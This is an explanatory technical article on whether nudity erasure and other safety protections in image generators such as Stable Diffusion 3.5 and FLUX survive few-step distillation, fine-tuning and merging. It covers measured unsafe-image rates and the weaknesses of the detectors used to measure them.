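# How safety and fairness protections carry over to distilled and fine-tuned image generators

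## How derived image generators are made, and where protections sit in them

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description. Some developers offer theirs only through a web service, while others publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained network. Once the weights are published, anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the generator, speed it up, retrain it or blend it with another. A modified version is called a derived model, and the generator it comes from is its source model.

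Developers and researchers also build protections into source models. They may use concept erasure, also called unlearning, to remove a model's ability to depict nudity or a living artist's style. They may also use debiasing to change the mix of genders or skin tones among the people a model depicts. All such measures, including filters, are called mitigations. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, point out that researchers developed and tested erasure on slow, full-length generators, while products increasingly ship fast derived versions as drop-in replacements. Whether a protection carries over depends on how the derived model was made and where in the system the protection sits.

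### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and clean it up in steps. To save computation, they work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the early work on erasure, consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and the decoder.

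To train the denoising network, developers take the latent of a real picture and mix noise into it. In a diffusion model the network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. In a flow-matching model the mixture lies on a straight line between picture and noise,

z = (1 − σ) · picture + σ · noise,

where the noise level σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the direction of that line, noise minus picture, known as the velocity. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity. To generate, the sampler starts at σ = 1, gets a velocity from the network, moves the latent a short way towards the clean end, and repeats.

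Each prediction is accurate only near the point where the network makes it, so the steps have to be short and an image takes many of them. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 32 or 64. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large runs 28 steps by default and FLUX Dev runs 50.

The prompt enters through the text encoder, a language model that turns words into vectors. Older denoising networks, the U-Nets of the first Stable Diffusion versions, receive these vectors through cross-attention layers. Newer ones are transformers that process text and image pieces together. The encoder is a separate component, and developers often leave it unchanged while they train the rest. For example, the Z-Image generator uses an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, as its encoder and kept it frozen throughout training, according to its technical report, *Z-Image* (2025). Anyone who has the files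 can therefore replace one encoder with another of the same type.

### Guidance

A generator that merely takes the prompt as an input tends to follow it loosely. Guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the network makes two predictions, one without the prompt and one with it, and the sampler enlarges the difference between them:

guided = without + scale × (with − without).

Real predictions are large arrays of numbers, but a single pair can show the arithmetic. Suppose the network predicts 2 without the prompt and 5 with it. A guidance scale of 3.5 gives 2 + 3.5 × (5 − 2) = 12.5. A scale of 0 gives 2, so the prompt has no effect, and a scale of 1 gives 5, the prompted prediction. Above 1, the sampler also moves away from the unprompted prediction, as the overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

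Ho and Salimans introduced the technique in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network to make both predictions by randomly deleting the condition (in their case a class label) during training, so that it also learned to work without one. Their formula counts the scale differently, as (1 + w) × with − w × without, so their w of 2.5 is equivalent to the 3.5 in the toy case. Comparing guidance settings across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses. Guidance doubles the number of network evaluations, and stronger guidance makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike.

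Some models avoid the double evaluation. FLUX Dev takes the guidance scale as an extra input and returns the guided prediction in a single pass. Ziv and Sharif call this guidance distillation, and it does not change the number of steps. Many fast models go further and learn to copy a teacher that runs at a chosen scale. In the toy case, such a student learns to return 12.5 directly when it gets the prompt. The guidance is then part of the weights, and users can no longer adjust it as a separate step. The instructions for Hugging Face's *Z Image Turbo FP8*, a compressed copy of one fast model, therefore set guidance to 0, which switches the separate step off. Building guidance into the weights is also one suspected reason why erasure works less well on fast models.

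### Few-step distillation

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output. In few-step distillation, the student learns to do in about one to eight steps what the teacher does in 25 to 50. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher's weights, and it may be trained without any real images. *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation* (Zhou, Gu and Wang, 2025) trains students from the teacher alone, adding real images when more varied output is wanted. This matters for safety because a student trained only from its teacher can hardly learn a concept the teacher lacks. Progressive distillation, the oldest method, trains a student to match two teacher steps with one, then repeats the procedure, halving the number of steps each time.

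Consistency training uses the fact that every point on a path from noise to picture leads to the same picture. The student learns to jump from any point on the path straight to its end, and the loss penalises it when two points on one path produce different results. After training, a single jump from pure noise gives a complete image. A few more rounds of adding noise and jumping again improve the detail. LCM in the names of many fast models stands for latent consistency model, the version of this method that works on latents.

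In adversarial distillation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the student's pictures from a set of reference pictures, and the student learns to fool it. This keeps one-step images sharp, whereas training the student only to imitate its teacher would blur them. Adversarial Diffusion Distillation (ADD), the method behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, adds a loss that keeps the student's output close to the teacher's. The latent version, LADD, uses the teacher's own output as reference pictures. FLUX Schnell was made with LADD, though its makers have not disclosed which teacher they used. If the reference pictures are real photographs instead, the discriminator can push the student towards content that nobody checked against the teacher's protections.

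Shortcut training gives the network the step length as an input. It trains the student to land in one long step where two steps of half the length would, so longer steps build on shorter ones. Ziv and Sharif use a variant for existing flow-matching models, called SCFM. The two half-steps come from the frozen, guided teacher in part of the loss, and from the student or a running average of its weights in the rest. SCFM is designed for three to eight steps, needs much less training than the adversarial methods and stays closer to the teacher.

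Several recent models use a fourth approach, distribution matching distillation (DMD), which does not require the student to follow the teacher's paths. An auxiliary network models the student's current output, and training shifts that output towards images to which the teacher assigns higher probability. The Z-Image team used a refined form of DMD to cut the number of network evaluations per image from about 100 to 8. They found that the guidance in the teacher's signal drives most of the learning, while matching the distributions mainly keeps training stable. They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for images that score well on human preference. Because this step goes beyond imitating the teacher, the behaviour of the resulting model, Z-Image-Turbo, may not match the teacher's where nobody has tested it.

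Few-step models are now common. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Salvation Lies Within*, list the distilled versions of FLUX.2 [klein], which need four steps, and Z-Image-Turbo, which needs eight. Others followed in June 2026, including the model in *Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026) and the four-step versions in *SeFi-Image* (2026). The largest SeFi-Image turbo model typically scores one to four points below its teacher on benchmarks of picture quality, prompt following and text rendering. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) produces a two-step student from the eight-step Z-Image-Turbo, which was itself distilled from Z-Image. Any protection in the original Z-Image therefore has to survive two rounds of distillation to reach the student.

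### Fine-tuning, LoRA and merging

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new pictures. Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the denoising network. Fine-tuning is called benign when the pictures are harmless and the purpose is ordinary, such as learning a drawing style. DreamBooth, a popular form of fine-tuning, teaches the model one specific subject, such as somebody's dog, from a few photographs and ties it to a word that the user can put in prompts.

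Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer then uses W + BA. Z-Image's layers are 3,840 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width has about 14.7 million entries. A LoRA of rank 64 for the same matrix has about 0.49 million, or 3 percent as many. Users can share this addition as a separate file, switch it on and off, try it on another model with the same layers, or merge it permanently into the weights.

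Merging averages the weights of several models with the same architecture, giving each model a chosen share. It needs no training. Companies also merge models. The Z-Image developers, for example, fine-tuned several versions of their model with different strengths and published a weighted average. Merging can weaken a protection. If only one of two parent models has an erasure, an equal merge keeps half of the erasure's change to each weight. Because neural networks are not linear, half the change may have much less than half the effect, or more than half.

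A community variant is a fine-tuned or merged model that users publish on a sharing platform. Many start from a slow source model because ordinary fine-tuning trains the network on noised versions of the new pictures, while a few-step sampler passes through rather different states. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that this mismatch can damage a distilled model and make its pictures blurry. In the model card for its undistilled *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs recommends that version for fine-tuning and LoRA training, and notes that its output is more diverse than that of the distilled versions. A developer who releases both versions has to protect both, since people will use the distilled one and build on the undistilled one.

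### How erasure changes a model

The best-known erasure method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It turns guidance around. Where guidance adds a multiple of the difference between the two predictions, ESD subtracts one, and trains the network to give the result as its answer to the prompt:

target = without − η × (with − without).

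With the toy numbers and a multiple η of 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1. The prompt "nudity" used to produce 5 and should now produce −1, which is further from 5 than the unprompted 2 is. If the unprompted prediction stays at 2, guidance at sampling time strengthens the erasure by pushing the prediction further, to 2 + 3.5 × (−1 − 2) = −8.5.

The method needs no outside images. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training makes a partly denoised image from the concept's name, and the frozen copy makes predictions on that image with and without the name. The loss is the squared distance between the target, which is computed from those two predictions, and the trained copy's own prediction given the name. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates, one image at a time.

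They also found that the effect depends on which weights are trained. Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) makes the erasure depend on the wording of the prompt, which suits an artist's name. Training the other layers (ESD-u) suppresses the concept whatever the prompt says. They preferred this for nudity, since a model can produce a naked figure even when the prompt doesn't mention one. On 4,703 test prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 images with exposed body parts, and the ESD-u version made 134. A larger η removes more of the concept but damages other content. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on pictures of unrelated objects from 7 to 34 percent.

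Gandikota and colleagues concluded that a model with a concept erased is safe to distribute, because there is no filter for the user to switch off. This argument is reasonable for people who only run the model, but weaker for people who train it further, because the erasure loss constrains the network's output for a prompt and does not test whether the weights could still form the concept. Their own results include partial failures. After they erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54 percent of the images, down from 74 percent, and often the crosses had gone but the building remained. When later training that is not aimed at an erased concept brings it back, this is called re-emergence.

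Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no iterative training. In the set-up of *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), it uses a single least-squares formula to rewrite the key and value projections, the matrices through which the text reaches the image network. Debiasing by fine-tuning updates weights like any other fine-tuning, with a loss that falls as the people generated for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" come closer to a chosen demographic distribution.

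### Where a mitigation can sit

Besides editing the generator's weights, developers can build protections into the training data, an outside filter, the sampling process or the text encoder. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, but the model still made 417 images with exposed body parts on the same 4,703 prompts. The first Stable Diffusion came with an outside filter that blanked unsafe pictures; according to an online tutorial from August 2022, users could remove it in five seconds. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a guidance term that steers each sampling step away from unsafe content. Other researchers edit the text encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes one such method, AdvUn, whose developers compared edits in different layers of the encoder and the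 image network and found that edits in the encoder held up best against adversarial prompts.

A single release often combines several of these protections. For FLUX.2 [klein], Black Forest Labs reports that it filtered the training data, fine-tuned the model for safety over several rounds, and included prompt and image filters in the code repository. The licence for the 9-billion-parameter version requires users to run filters or review images by hand. For the 4-billion-parameter version, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the company only encourages this. NVIDIA republishes the smaller model and, in *flux 2 klein 4b*, tells users to set up their own content filtering and abuse monitoring.

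The table lists what should happen to a mitigation in each place, based only on how distillation, fine-tuning and republishing work. Experiments may contradict these expectations.

| Place of the mitigation | Source model distilled | Source model fine-tuned | Model republished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The student inherits the gaps, unless its own training pictures fill them | New pictures can supply what the filter took out | Stays, as part of the weights |
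| Generator weights (ESD, UCE, debiasing) | The student copies the changed behaviour on the prompts it trains on; elsewhere the outcome is open | The edited weights can move, and nothing in the new loss holds them in place | Stays, as part of the weights |
| Separate adapter (LoRA) | The student absorbs it if it was active in the teacher; otherwise someone must attach it to the student, whose layers have to match | The adapter stays the same while the weights beneath it change | Disappears if the publisher leaves out the file |
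| Text encoder | Stays if the student ships with the edited encoder | Stays if the encoder remains frozen | Stays until someone swaps in the original encoder |
| Sampling procedure | Stops working as designed if the student has baked-in guidance | Still runs, though the directions it relies on may have shifted | Depends on whether the new host runs the same code |
| Outside filter | Still works, but may have more to catch | Still works, but may have more to catch | Disappears unless the new publisher installs it |

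The entry on sampling follows from the toy numbers. A procedure that steers away from a concept needs the 2 and the 5 separately, but a student with baked-in guidance returns only 12.5, in one pass. The entries for generator weights are the least certain. An erasure may survive because the student starts from the edited weights and copies an edited teacher. But a distillation run for general use may contain few prompts that touch the erased concept, so the training may do little to preserve the erasure. The table also assumes that erasure came before distillation. Someone who has only the fast model must erase the concept after distillation, on a network that ESD and UCE were not designed for.

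### NudeNet and the unsafe rate

Most erasure experiments measure success with an automatic detector, usually NudeNet. This image-recognition network draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label, such as "exposed buttocks", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers choose which labels count and the minimum confidence. Ziv and Sharif use the default threshold of 0.2 and call an image unsafe if it has at least one box with any of five labels for explicit nudity. The unsafe rate is the share of generated images that the detector flags.

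The rate of unsafe images depends heavily on the prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 796 of 4,703 images flagged (17 percent) on the I2P prompt collection, but many I2P prompts don't mention nudity. Ziv and Sharif found I2P too tame for their main test and drew 1,000 prompts from a more explicit set, on which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has an unsafe rate of 24 percent. Because the prompts differ, these two figures don't show that the newer model is worse.

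The choice of detector matters as much. A second detector, SD-Checker, flags 54 percent of the same images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It compares the whole picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts instead of looking for particular body parts, so it can flag a suggestive scene in which NudeNet detects nothing. Ziv and Sharif nevertheless found the two detectors consistent with each other, and cite earlier work in which both agreed with human judges. Comparing a source model with its derived model is therefore much more informative than either rate alone, provided that the prompts and detector stay the same.

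An average over images also understates how often a user who keeps trying can get an unsafe image. Ziv and Sharif generated five images per prompt and counted the prompt as unsafe if NudeNet flagged any of them. By this measure, the unsafe rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 24 percent to 52 percent.

Detectors miss some unsafe images and flag some safe ones. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that NudeNet falsely flagged male genitalia too often, so they checked those images by hand. A model that produces only blur has an unsafe rate of zero, so careful studies also report image quality. The unsafe rate doesn't show whether a picture depicts a real person or a child, and it doesn't measure violence or demographic balance, which need their own detectors. Human raters would be better at judging whether an erasure worked, but Ziv and Sharif note that the raters would have to look at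 large numbers of explicit images.

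## Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX: unsafe images before and after distillation

People who distil image generators commonly assume that the student is as safe as its teacher. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026), which presents a method for making four-step students, gives the usual reasoning that, because the method only distils an existing model, its risks are "largely inherited" from the teacher and not amplified. Ziv and Sharif tested this assumption on generators that had not undergone erasure.

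The test required students whose teachers are known. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is the teacher of its fast version, Turbo. The makers of FLUX Schnell, the released fast version of FLUX, have not named its teacher, so Ziv and Sharif trained their own student from FLUX Dev using the shortcut method SCFM. They chose SCFM partly because it takes little compute. The resulting student, FLUX SCFM, is FLUX Dev plus a LoRA of rank 64. They ran every model at its recommended settings, with 28 steps for Large, 50 for Dev and 4 for the fast models. They randomly selected 1,000 prompts from NSFW-56k, a collection of sexually explicit prompts. Each model generated five images per prompt, for a total of 5,000.

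The table gives the results in percent. The "any of five" columns give the share of prompts with at least one flagged image.

| Model | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, images | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 81.5 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3 | 58.7 | 66.5 | 86.7 |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6 | 55.7 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
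| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 90.2 |
| FLUX Schnell (teacher undisclosed) | 23.5 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 80.2 |

Both students did worse than their teachers on all four measures. NudeNet flagged 1,616 of Turbo's images and 1,216 of Large's, an increase of a third. It flagged 28 percent more images from SCFM than from Dev. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the five images for each prompt always got the same verdict, leaving only 1,000 independent trials per model, the NudeNet gaps would be about three and a half to four times their standard error.

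The any-of-five rates rose less in proportion, by 12 percent for Stable Diffusion and 15 percent for FLUX. Among the prompts that gave at least one unsafe image, NudeNet flagged an average of 2.3 of Large's five images and 2.8 of Turbo's. The students therefore produce nudity for somewhat more prompts, and more consistently when they do. Five tries with Large are already enough to get nudity on more than half of the tested prompts, so part of Turbo's effect is to reduce the number of retries needed.

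Turbo's images also tend to be more explicit. Ziv and Sharif scored each image's severity by its highest similarity to any concept on SD-Checker's list. Of all the images from Large and Turbo that scored above 0.25, 77 percent came from Turbo.

### The effect of the step count

Ziv and Sharif then varied the number of steps within the same model. They first used a single prompt for an erotic photo of a woman and made 200 images at each step count, reusing the same starting noise. They used CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a shared space, to measure how close each picture was to the word "nudity". Cutting FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 8 raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.261. Cutting Turbo from 8 steps to 1 raised it from 0.231 to 0.248. These are modest changes on one prompt, and Turbo's pictures are also clearly worse at one step than at four.

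The larger experiment reused the 1,000 explicit prompts and ran the full-length models at 16 steps, which is still enough for a coherent picture. It included versions of Large and Dev from which Ziv and Sharif had already erased nudity, using ESD for Large and EraseAnything, a LoRA-based method designed for flow-matching models, for Dev. The table gives the percentages at the default step count and then at 16 steps.

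| Model | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, images | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large | 24.3 → 24.9 | 52.4 → 53.9 | 54.2 → 55.7 | 81.5 → 83.7 |
| FLUX Dev | 25.6 → 28.1 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 61.1 → 61.2 | 85.7 → 84.2 |
| SD 3.5 Large, erased | 8.2 → 8.6 | 26.5 → 28.5 | 38.9 → 40.7 | 71.9 → 71.4 |
| FLUX Dev, erased | 8.2 → 10.0 | 25.5 → 30.8 | 45.5 → 48.6 | 76.3 → 78.2 |

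The number of unsafe images rose in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons. The two exceptions are in the last column, for the original FLUX Dev and the erased Large. For the original Large, the NudeNet increase is 30 images in 5,000, which would mean little on its own. The erased FLUX Dev had the largest relative increase, with over a fifth more unsafe images. Since the user sets the step count, a developer who tests an erasure only at 50 steps will overestimate how well it works for people who run the model with fewer steps.

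The step count probably explains only part of the gap between teacher and student. Cutting Large's steps from 28 to 16 raised its NudeNet rate by 0.6 percentage points, while Turbo's rate is 8 points above Large's. Running the teacher at four steps would be the most direct check, but an undistilled model can't make a usable picture in so few steps.

### FLUX Schnell

FLUX Schnell is also a four-step model, yet it scored lower than FLUX Dev on all four nudity measures. The 2.1-point difference on NudeNet could be noise by the cautious estimate used above, but the 4.9-point difference on SD-Checker is less likely to be.

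Ziv and Sharif leave Schnell out of their teacher-student comparison because its teacher may not be Dev, which derives from FLUX Pro, a model with closed weights. This is fair if the claim is that distillation makes a student less safe than its own teacher, since Schnell's unknown teacher may have been safer than Schnell. But Schnell still counts against the broader idea that four-step models as a class are less safe than full-length ones. Without Schnell, the narrower claim rests on two pairs, and Ziv and Sharif trained one of the two students themselves. The evidence is stronger because the two students were distilled by very different methods, one adversarial and one based on consistency.

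### Obedience to the prompt, guidance and training data

Because the prompts are requests for nudity, a student that follows prompts better would have a higher unsafe rate even if distillation had removed no protection.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the same Stable Diffusion pair in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* and found some evidence for this. Both models often responded to complicated prompts with garbled pictures or pictures of the prompt's own text. On 50 prompts taken from posts on the message board 4chan, Large produced such damaged images 80 percent of the time and Turbo 66 percent. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, the figures were 75.5 and 66.5 percent, so the offensive words were not the main cause. Their classifier labelled 99.4 percent of the damaged images from the unsafe prompts as safe, so a teacher can look safer because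 it produces more of them.

On ordinary prompts, however, the students don't seem more capable than their teachers. Ziv and Sharif measured quality with HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences that takes the prompt into account. Turbo scored 0.287 to Large's 0.291, and FLUX SCFM scored 0.278 to Dev's 0.294. Because HPSv2 combines prompt following with visual appeal, these results don't rule out that the students follow prompts better in general, but they don't support it either.

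Guidance is a more serious confound. Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX SCFM at a guidance scale of 5, within its recommended range, and FLUX Dev at 3.5. With these prompts, stronger guidance pushes images towards nudity. They don't report unsafe rates for the two models at the same scale, but they did compare how strongly the prompt "nudity" changes each model's predictions, and the results were nearly identical at equal guidance. So guidance could plausibly explain much of the FLUX gap. Nobody outside Stability AI can make the corresponding check for Turbo, because its guidance is built into the model at an undisclosed strength.

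At the recommended settings, the student produces more nudity than the teacher. The cause hardly matters for choosing a model, but it matters more for deciding how to reduce the nudity. If guidance is responsible, lowering the guidance scale on FLUX SCFM should close part of the gap, but Turbo's users have no such setting.

New explicit training pictures are unlikely to explain the FLUX result. Ziv and Sharif trained the student on LAION-Pop, a set of web pictures, after removing every picture with an NSFW score of 0.2 or more. This kept over 90 percent of the set, and any effect of the filtering on the student should have been to lower the unsafe rate. They tested Turbo as released, so they could not filter its training data.

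### How far to trust the detectors

No human rated the images in these comparisons. Ziv and Sharif cite *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, as evidence that their two detectors are reliable, but in that comparison both detectors do worse on AI-generated images than on real ones. SD-Checker's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, falls from 0.833 on real images to 0.727 on AI-generated ones. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images and found that SD-Checker agreed with them only 59 percent of the time, against 89 percent for OpenAI's Moderation API. Their labels also covered violence, hate and politics, so the 59 percent probably understates how well SD-Checker detects nudity.

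These errors make the absolute rates doubtful. They would distort the comparison between teacher and student only if a detector made different mistakes on the two, for instance because the student's figures are sharper or more central in the frame. Nobody has ruled this out. But the two detectors work differently and still rank teacher and student in the same order in both pairs, so detector errors probably don't explain the whole difference.

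### Violence and other prompts

Ziv and Sharif also tested violent content, using prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt collection and a different detector, Q16. The step-count effect mostly holds. At 16 steps, the share of flagged images rises from 62.3 to 64.2 percent for Large and from 54.6 to 55.5 percent for Dev, although Dev's any-of-five rate falls slightly.

The teacher-student result does not hold for both pairs. Ziv and Sharif report the figures for teachers and students in separate tables and don't comment on how they compare. On violence, Turbo is safer than Large, at 56.4 percent against 62.3, but FLUX SCFM is less safe than Dev, at 59.7 percent against 54.6. Schnell, which was slightly safer than Dev on nudity, is less safe on violence, also at 59.7 percent.

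Turbo's lower violence rate suggests that it doesn't just follow every prompt more closely, since that should have increased violence as well as nudity. Something more specific to nudity seems to have changed, though the two tests use different detectors, so their results aren't strictly comparable. A developer can't infer from a nudity test how distillation has affected other kinds of content.

For the milder I2P prompts, Ziv and Sharif report rates only for the fast models. NudeNet flags 4.5 percent of Turbo's images, 4.3 percent of Schnell's and 6.3 percent of FLUX SCFM's. These rates are far lower than those for the more explicit prompts. Without figures for the teachers, though, we can't tell whether the students produce more unrequested nudity, which is the more important question for most users.

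Leng and colleagues tested both Stable Diffusion models on 220 I2P prompts, covering a wider range of unsafe content. One of their classifiers, Unsafe Diffusion, flagged 10.7 percent of Large's images and 4.7 percent of Turbo's. By the same classifier, Turbo was less safe on three of their five prompt sets and safer on two. The Moderation API, which agreed best with their human raters, flagged 20 percent of Turbo's images and 28 percent of Large's on a set of 30 long, detailed prompts. When they put an outside filter on both models and used the Moderation API to judge the images that got through, Turbo had the lower unsafe rate on all five sets. These findings don't contradict the nudity result, since the prompts and the definition of "unsafe" differ, but they are a reason not to call Turbo less safe in general.

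Even for nudity alone, the choice of prompts can change which model ranks as safer. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, Choi and Yoon (2026) tested two fast FLUX derivatives on prompts designed to get past protections. On 79 prompts from the Ring-A-Bell set, 65 percent of the eight-step model's images were flagged, compared with 71 percent of the four-step model's. On 400 prompts from the MMA-Diffusion set, the figures were 67 percent for the eight-step model and 42 percent for the four-step model. Neither model is the other's teacher, so the result doesn't measure the effect of distillation, but it is a reason to use more than one set of explicit prompts when comparing teachers and students.

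*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest support from another model family. Li and colleagues used their own classifier to test the older generator SDXL and two of its distilled versions. On sexual prompts, 22 percent of SDXL's images were unsafe, compared with 50 percent for SDXL-Turbo and 41 percent for SDXL-Lightning. On violent prompts, the shares were 18, 53 and 39 percent. These gaps are much larger than those in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, but SDXL is an outlier. Averaged over six kinds of harmful content, 83 percent of its images were safe, while none of the other 14 models tested got above 64 percent. Li and colleagues do not explain why SDXL did so well. Its distilled versions may have lost an unusual amount of protection, or something about how SDXL responds to this test may have made it look safer than it is.

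## Why concept erasure weakens on few-step models, and the DICE repair

Erasing a concept in the teacher before distillation requires a new distillation run for every concept, and users of FLUX Schnell can't do it at all because its teacher is undisclosed. Ziv and Sharif therefore applied existing erasure methods to finished students and compared the results with those for the teachers. Every student remained less safe than its teacher. They then looked for the causes and designed their own method, DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure).

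### Existing methods on finished students

The comparison centres on ESD, UCE and EraseAnything. The original ESD works on predicted noise, so *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) excludes it from a test on FLUX as incompatible with flow matching. Ziv and Sharif use velocities in the same formula instead, which works well on FLUX Dev. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lack the separate cross-attention layers that UCE normally edits, so Ziv and Sharif applied UCE to the layers where the text first enters.

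*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three designed for such models. It trains a LoRA with an ESD-type loss, a penalty on attention to the concept's word, and further losses to protect unrelated concepts. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains why the older methods fit FLUX badly. FLUX lacks the cross-attention layers, and it relies on a text encoder, T5, that represents whole sentences better than single words. The researchers compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of over 30,000 other vocabulary entries, and the closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that uses such vectors to decide which concepts are related will often choose wrongly, so the researchers had a language model choose unrelated concepts instead.

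The table gives the percentage of images NudeNet flagged on the 1,000 explicit prompts. The figures in brackets are the share of each model's original unsafe images that the erasure removed.

| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3 | 8.2 (66%) | 14.8 (39%) | 18.5 (24%) |
| SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3 | 15.0 (53%) | 29.9 (7%) | 22.5 (30%) |
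| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6 | 5.7 (78%) | 8.2 (68%) | 21.1 (18%) |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8 | 8.4 (74%) | 16.3 (50%) | 27.8 (15%) |
| FLUX Schnell (teacher undisclosed) | 23.5 | 17.9 (24%) | 16.1 (32%) | 18.2 (22%) |

Turbo still produces nearly twice as many unsafe images as Large after ESD, and twice as many after EraseAnything. Part of the gap exists because the students started from higher rates. ESD removed almost the same share of unsafe images from FLUX SCFM as from its teacher, and UCE removed a larger share from Turbo than from Large. The clearest failures are EraseAnything on Turbo and ESD on Schnell. Turbo and Schnell both come from adversarial distillation rather than the lighter SCFM training.

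ESD looks less effective on students when measured with SD-Checker. It removed 47 percent of the unsafe images from Dev but 35 percent from its student SCFM, and 28 percent from Large but 14 percent from its student Turbo. Careless settings probably don't explain the gap, because Ziv and Sharif had searched for the learning rate and erasure strength that removed the most nudity without spoiling the images.

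UCE was weak on both teachers and students. SPEED, a refinement of UCE, was weaker still and removed at most 11 percent of the unsafe images from any of the five models. Closed-form edits take only seconds. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* reports that its own formula removed ten kinds of object almost completely from FLUX. Objects such as cassette players may be easier to remove this way than nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it.

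The size of ESD's shortfall on Schnell is less certain than the table suggests, because the result depends on the test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, had already compared several erasure methods on that model. They used ordinary prompts that mention nudity and detected it in the images with LLaVA, a vision-language model. ESD cut the rate of unsafe images from 64 to 22 percent, a reduction of two-thirds, whereas Ziv and Sharif found a reduction of a quarter. The two studies used different prompts and detectors, and probably different settings.

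Erasure can also damage ordinary pictures. The next table gives the HPSv2 score for harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.2905 | 0.2877 | 0.2821 | 0.2894 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | 0.2874 | 0.2845 | 0.2754 | 0.2865 |
| FLUX Dev | 0.2938 | 0.2947 | 0.2936 | 0.2939 |
| FLUX SCFM | 0.2781 | 0.2784 | 0.2787 | 0.2781 |
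| FLUX Schnell | 0.2909 | 0.2796 | 0.2889 | 0.2908 |

EraseAnything worsened Turbo's score by 0.0120 and ESD worsened Schnell's by 0.0113, nearly four times the 0.0031 gap between Large and Turbo. Both combinations also erased poorly, so stronger training with the same losses would probably have ruined the pictures before it removed the nudity.

### The aims of speed and erasure don't conflict directly

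The simplest explanation would be that erasure undoes the weight changes that make a model fast, or that making the model fast undoes erasure. To test this, Ziv and Sharif compared gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights alters a loss fastest. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

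They ran the first eighth of SCFM training on both Large and Dev. Every eight steps, they also computed the ESD gradient for "nudity" on the same LoRA weights and at the same noise level, without applying it. Averaged over early, middle and late noise levels, the cosines between the SCFM and ESD gradients lay between −0.016 and +0.011. Individual steps varied more, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.09, but were not consistently positive or negative.

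Two unrelated directions among millions of weights are almost always close to orthogonal. The test is therefore a good reason to drop the simple explanation, but it doesn't support any particular alternative. It also covers only SCFM, because adversarial distillation took too much compute to repeat, even though the worst erasure failures occurred on adversarially distilled models.

### Heavily distilled students are more fragile

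Ziv and Sharif next measured how much a model's prediction changes after a small disturbance. They added noise to 500 real pictures and recorded the velocity each model predicted without a prompt. They then shifted the noisy latent by 0.1 percent of its length in eight random directions and recorded the largest change in velocity relative to the size of the shift. In another version, they shifted the weights instead of the latent.

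Turbo reacted 1.8 times as strongly as Large to changes in the latent, and 2.3 times as strongly to changes in the weights. Schnell reacted 4.8 and 4.4 times as strongly as Dev, respectively. FLUX SCFM reacted about as strongly as Dev, with factors of 1.0 and 1.1. When Ziv and Sharif varied the number and size of the shifts to the latent, Schnell's latent factor stayed between 3.7 and 4.9.

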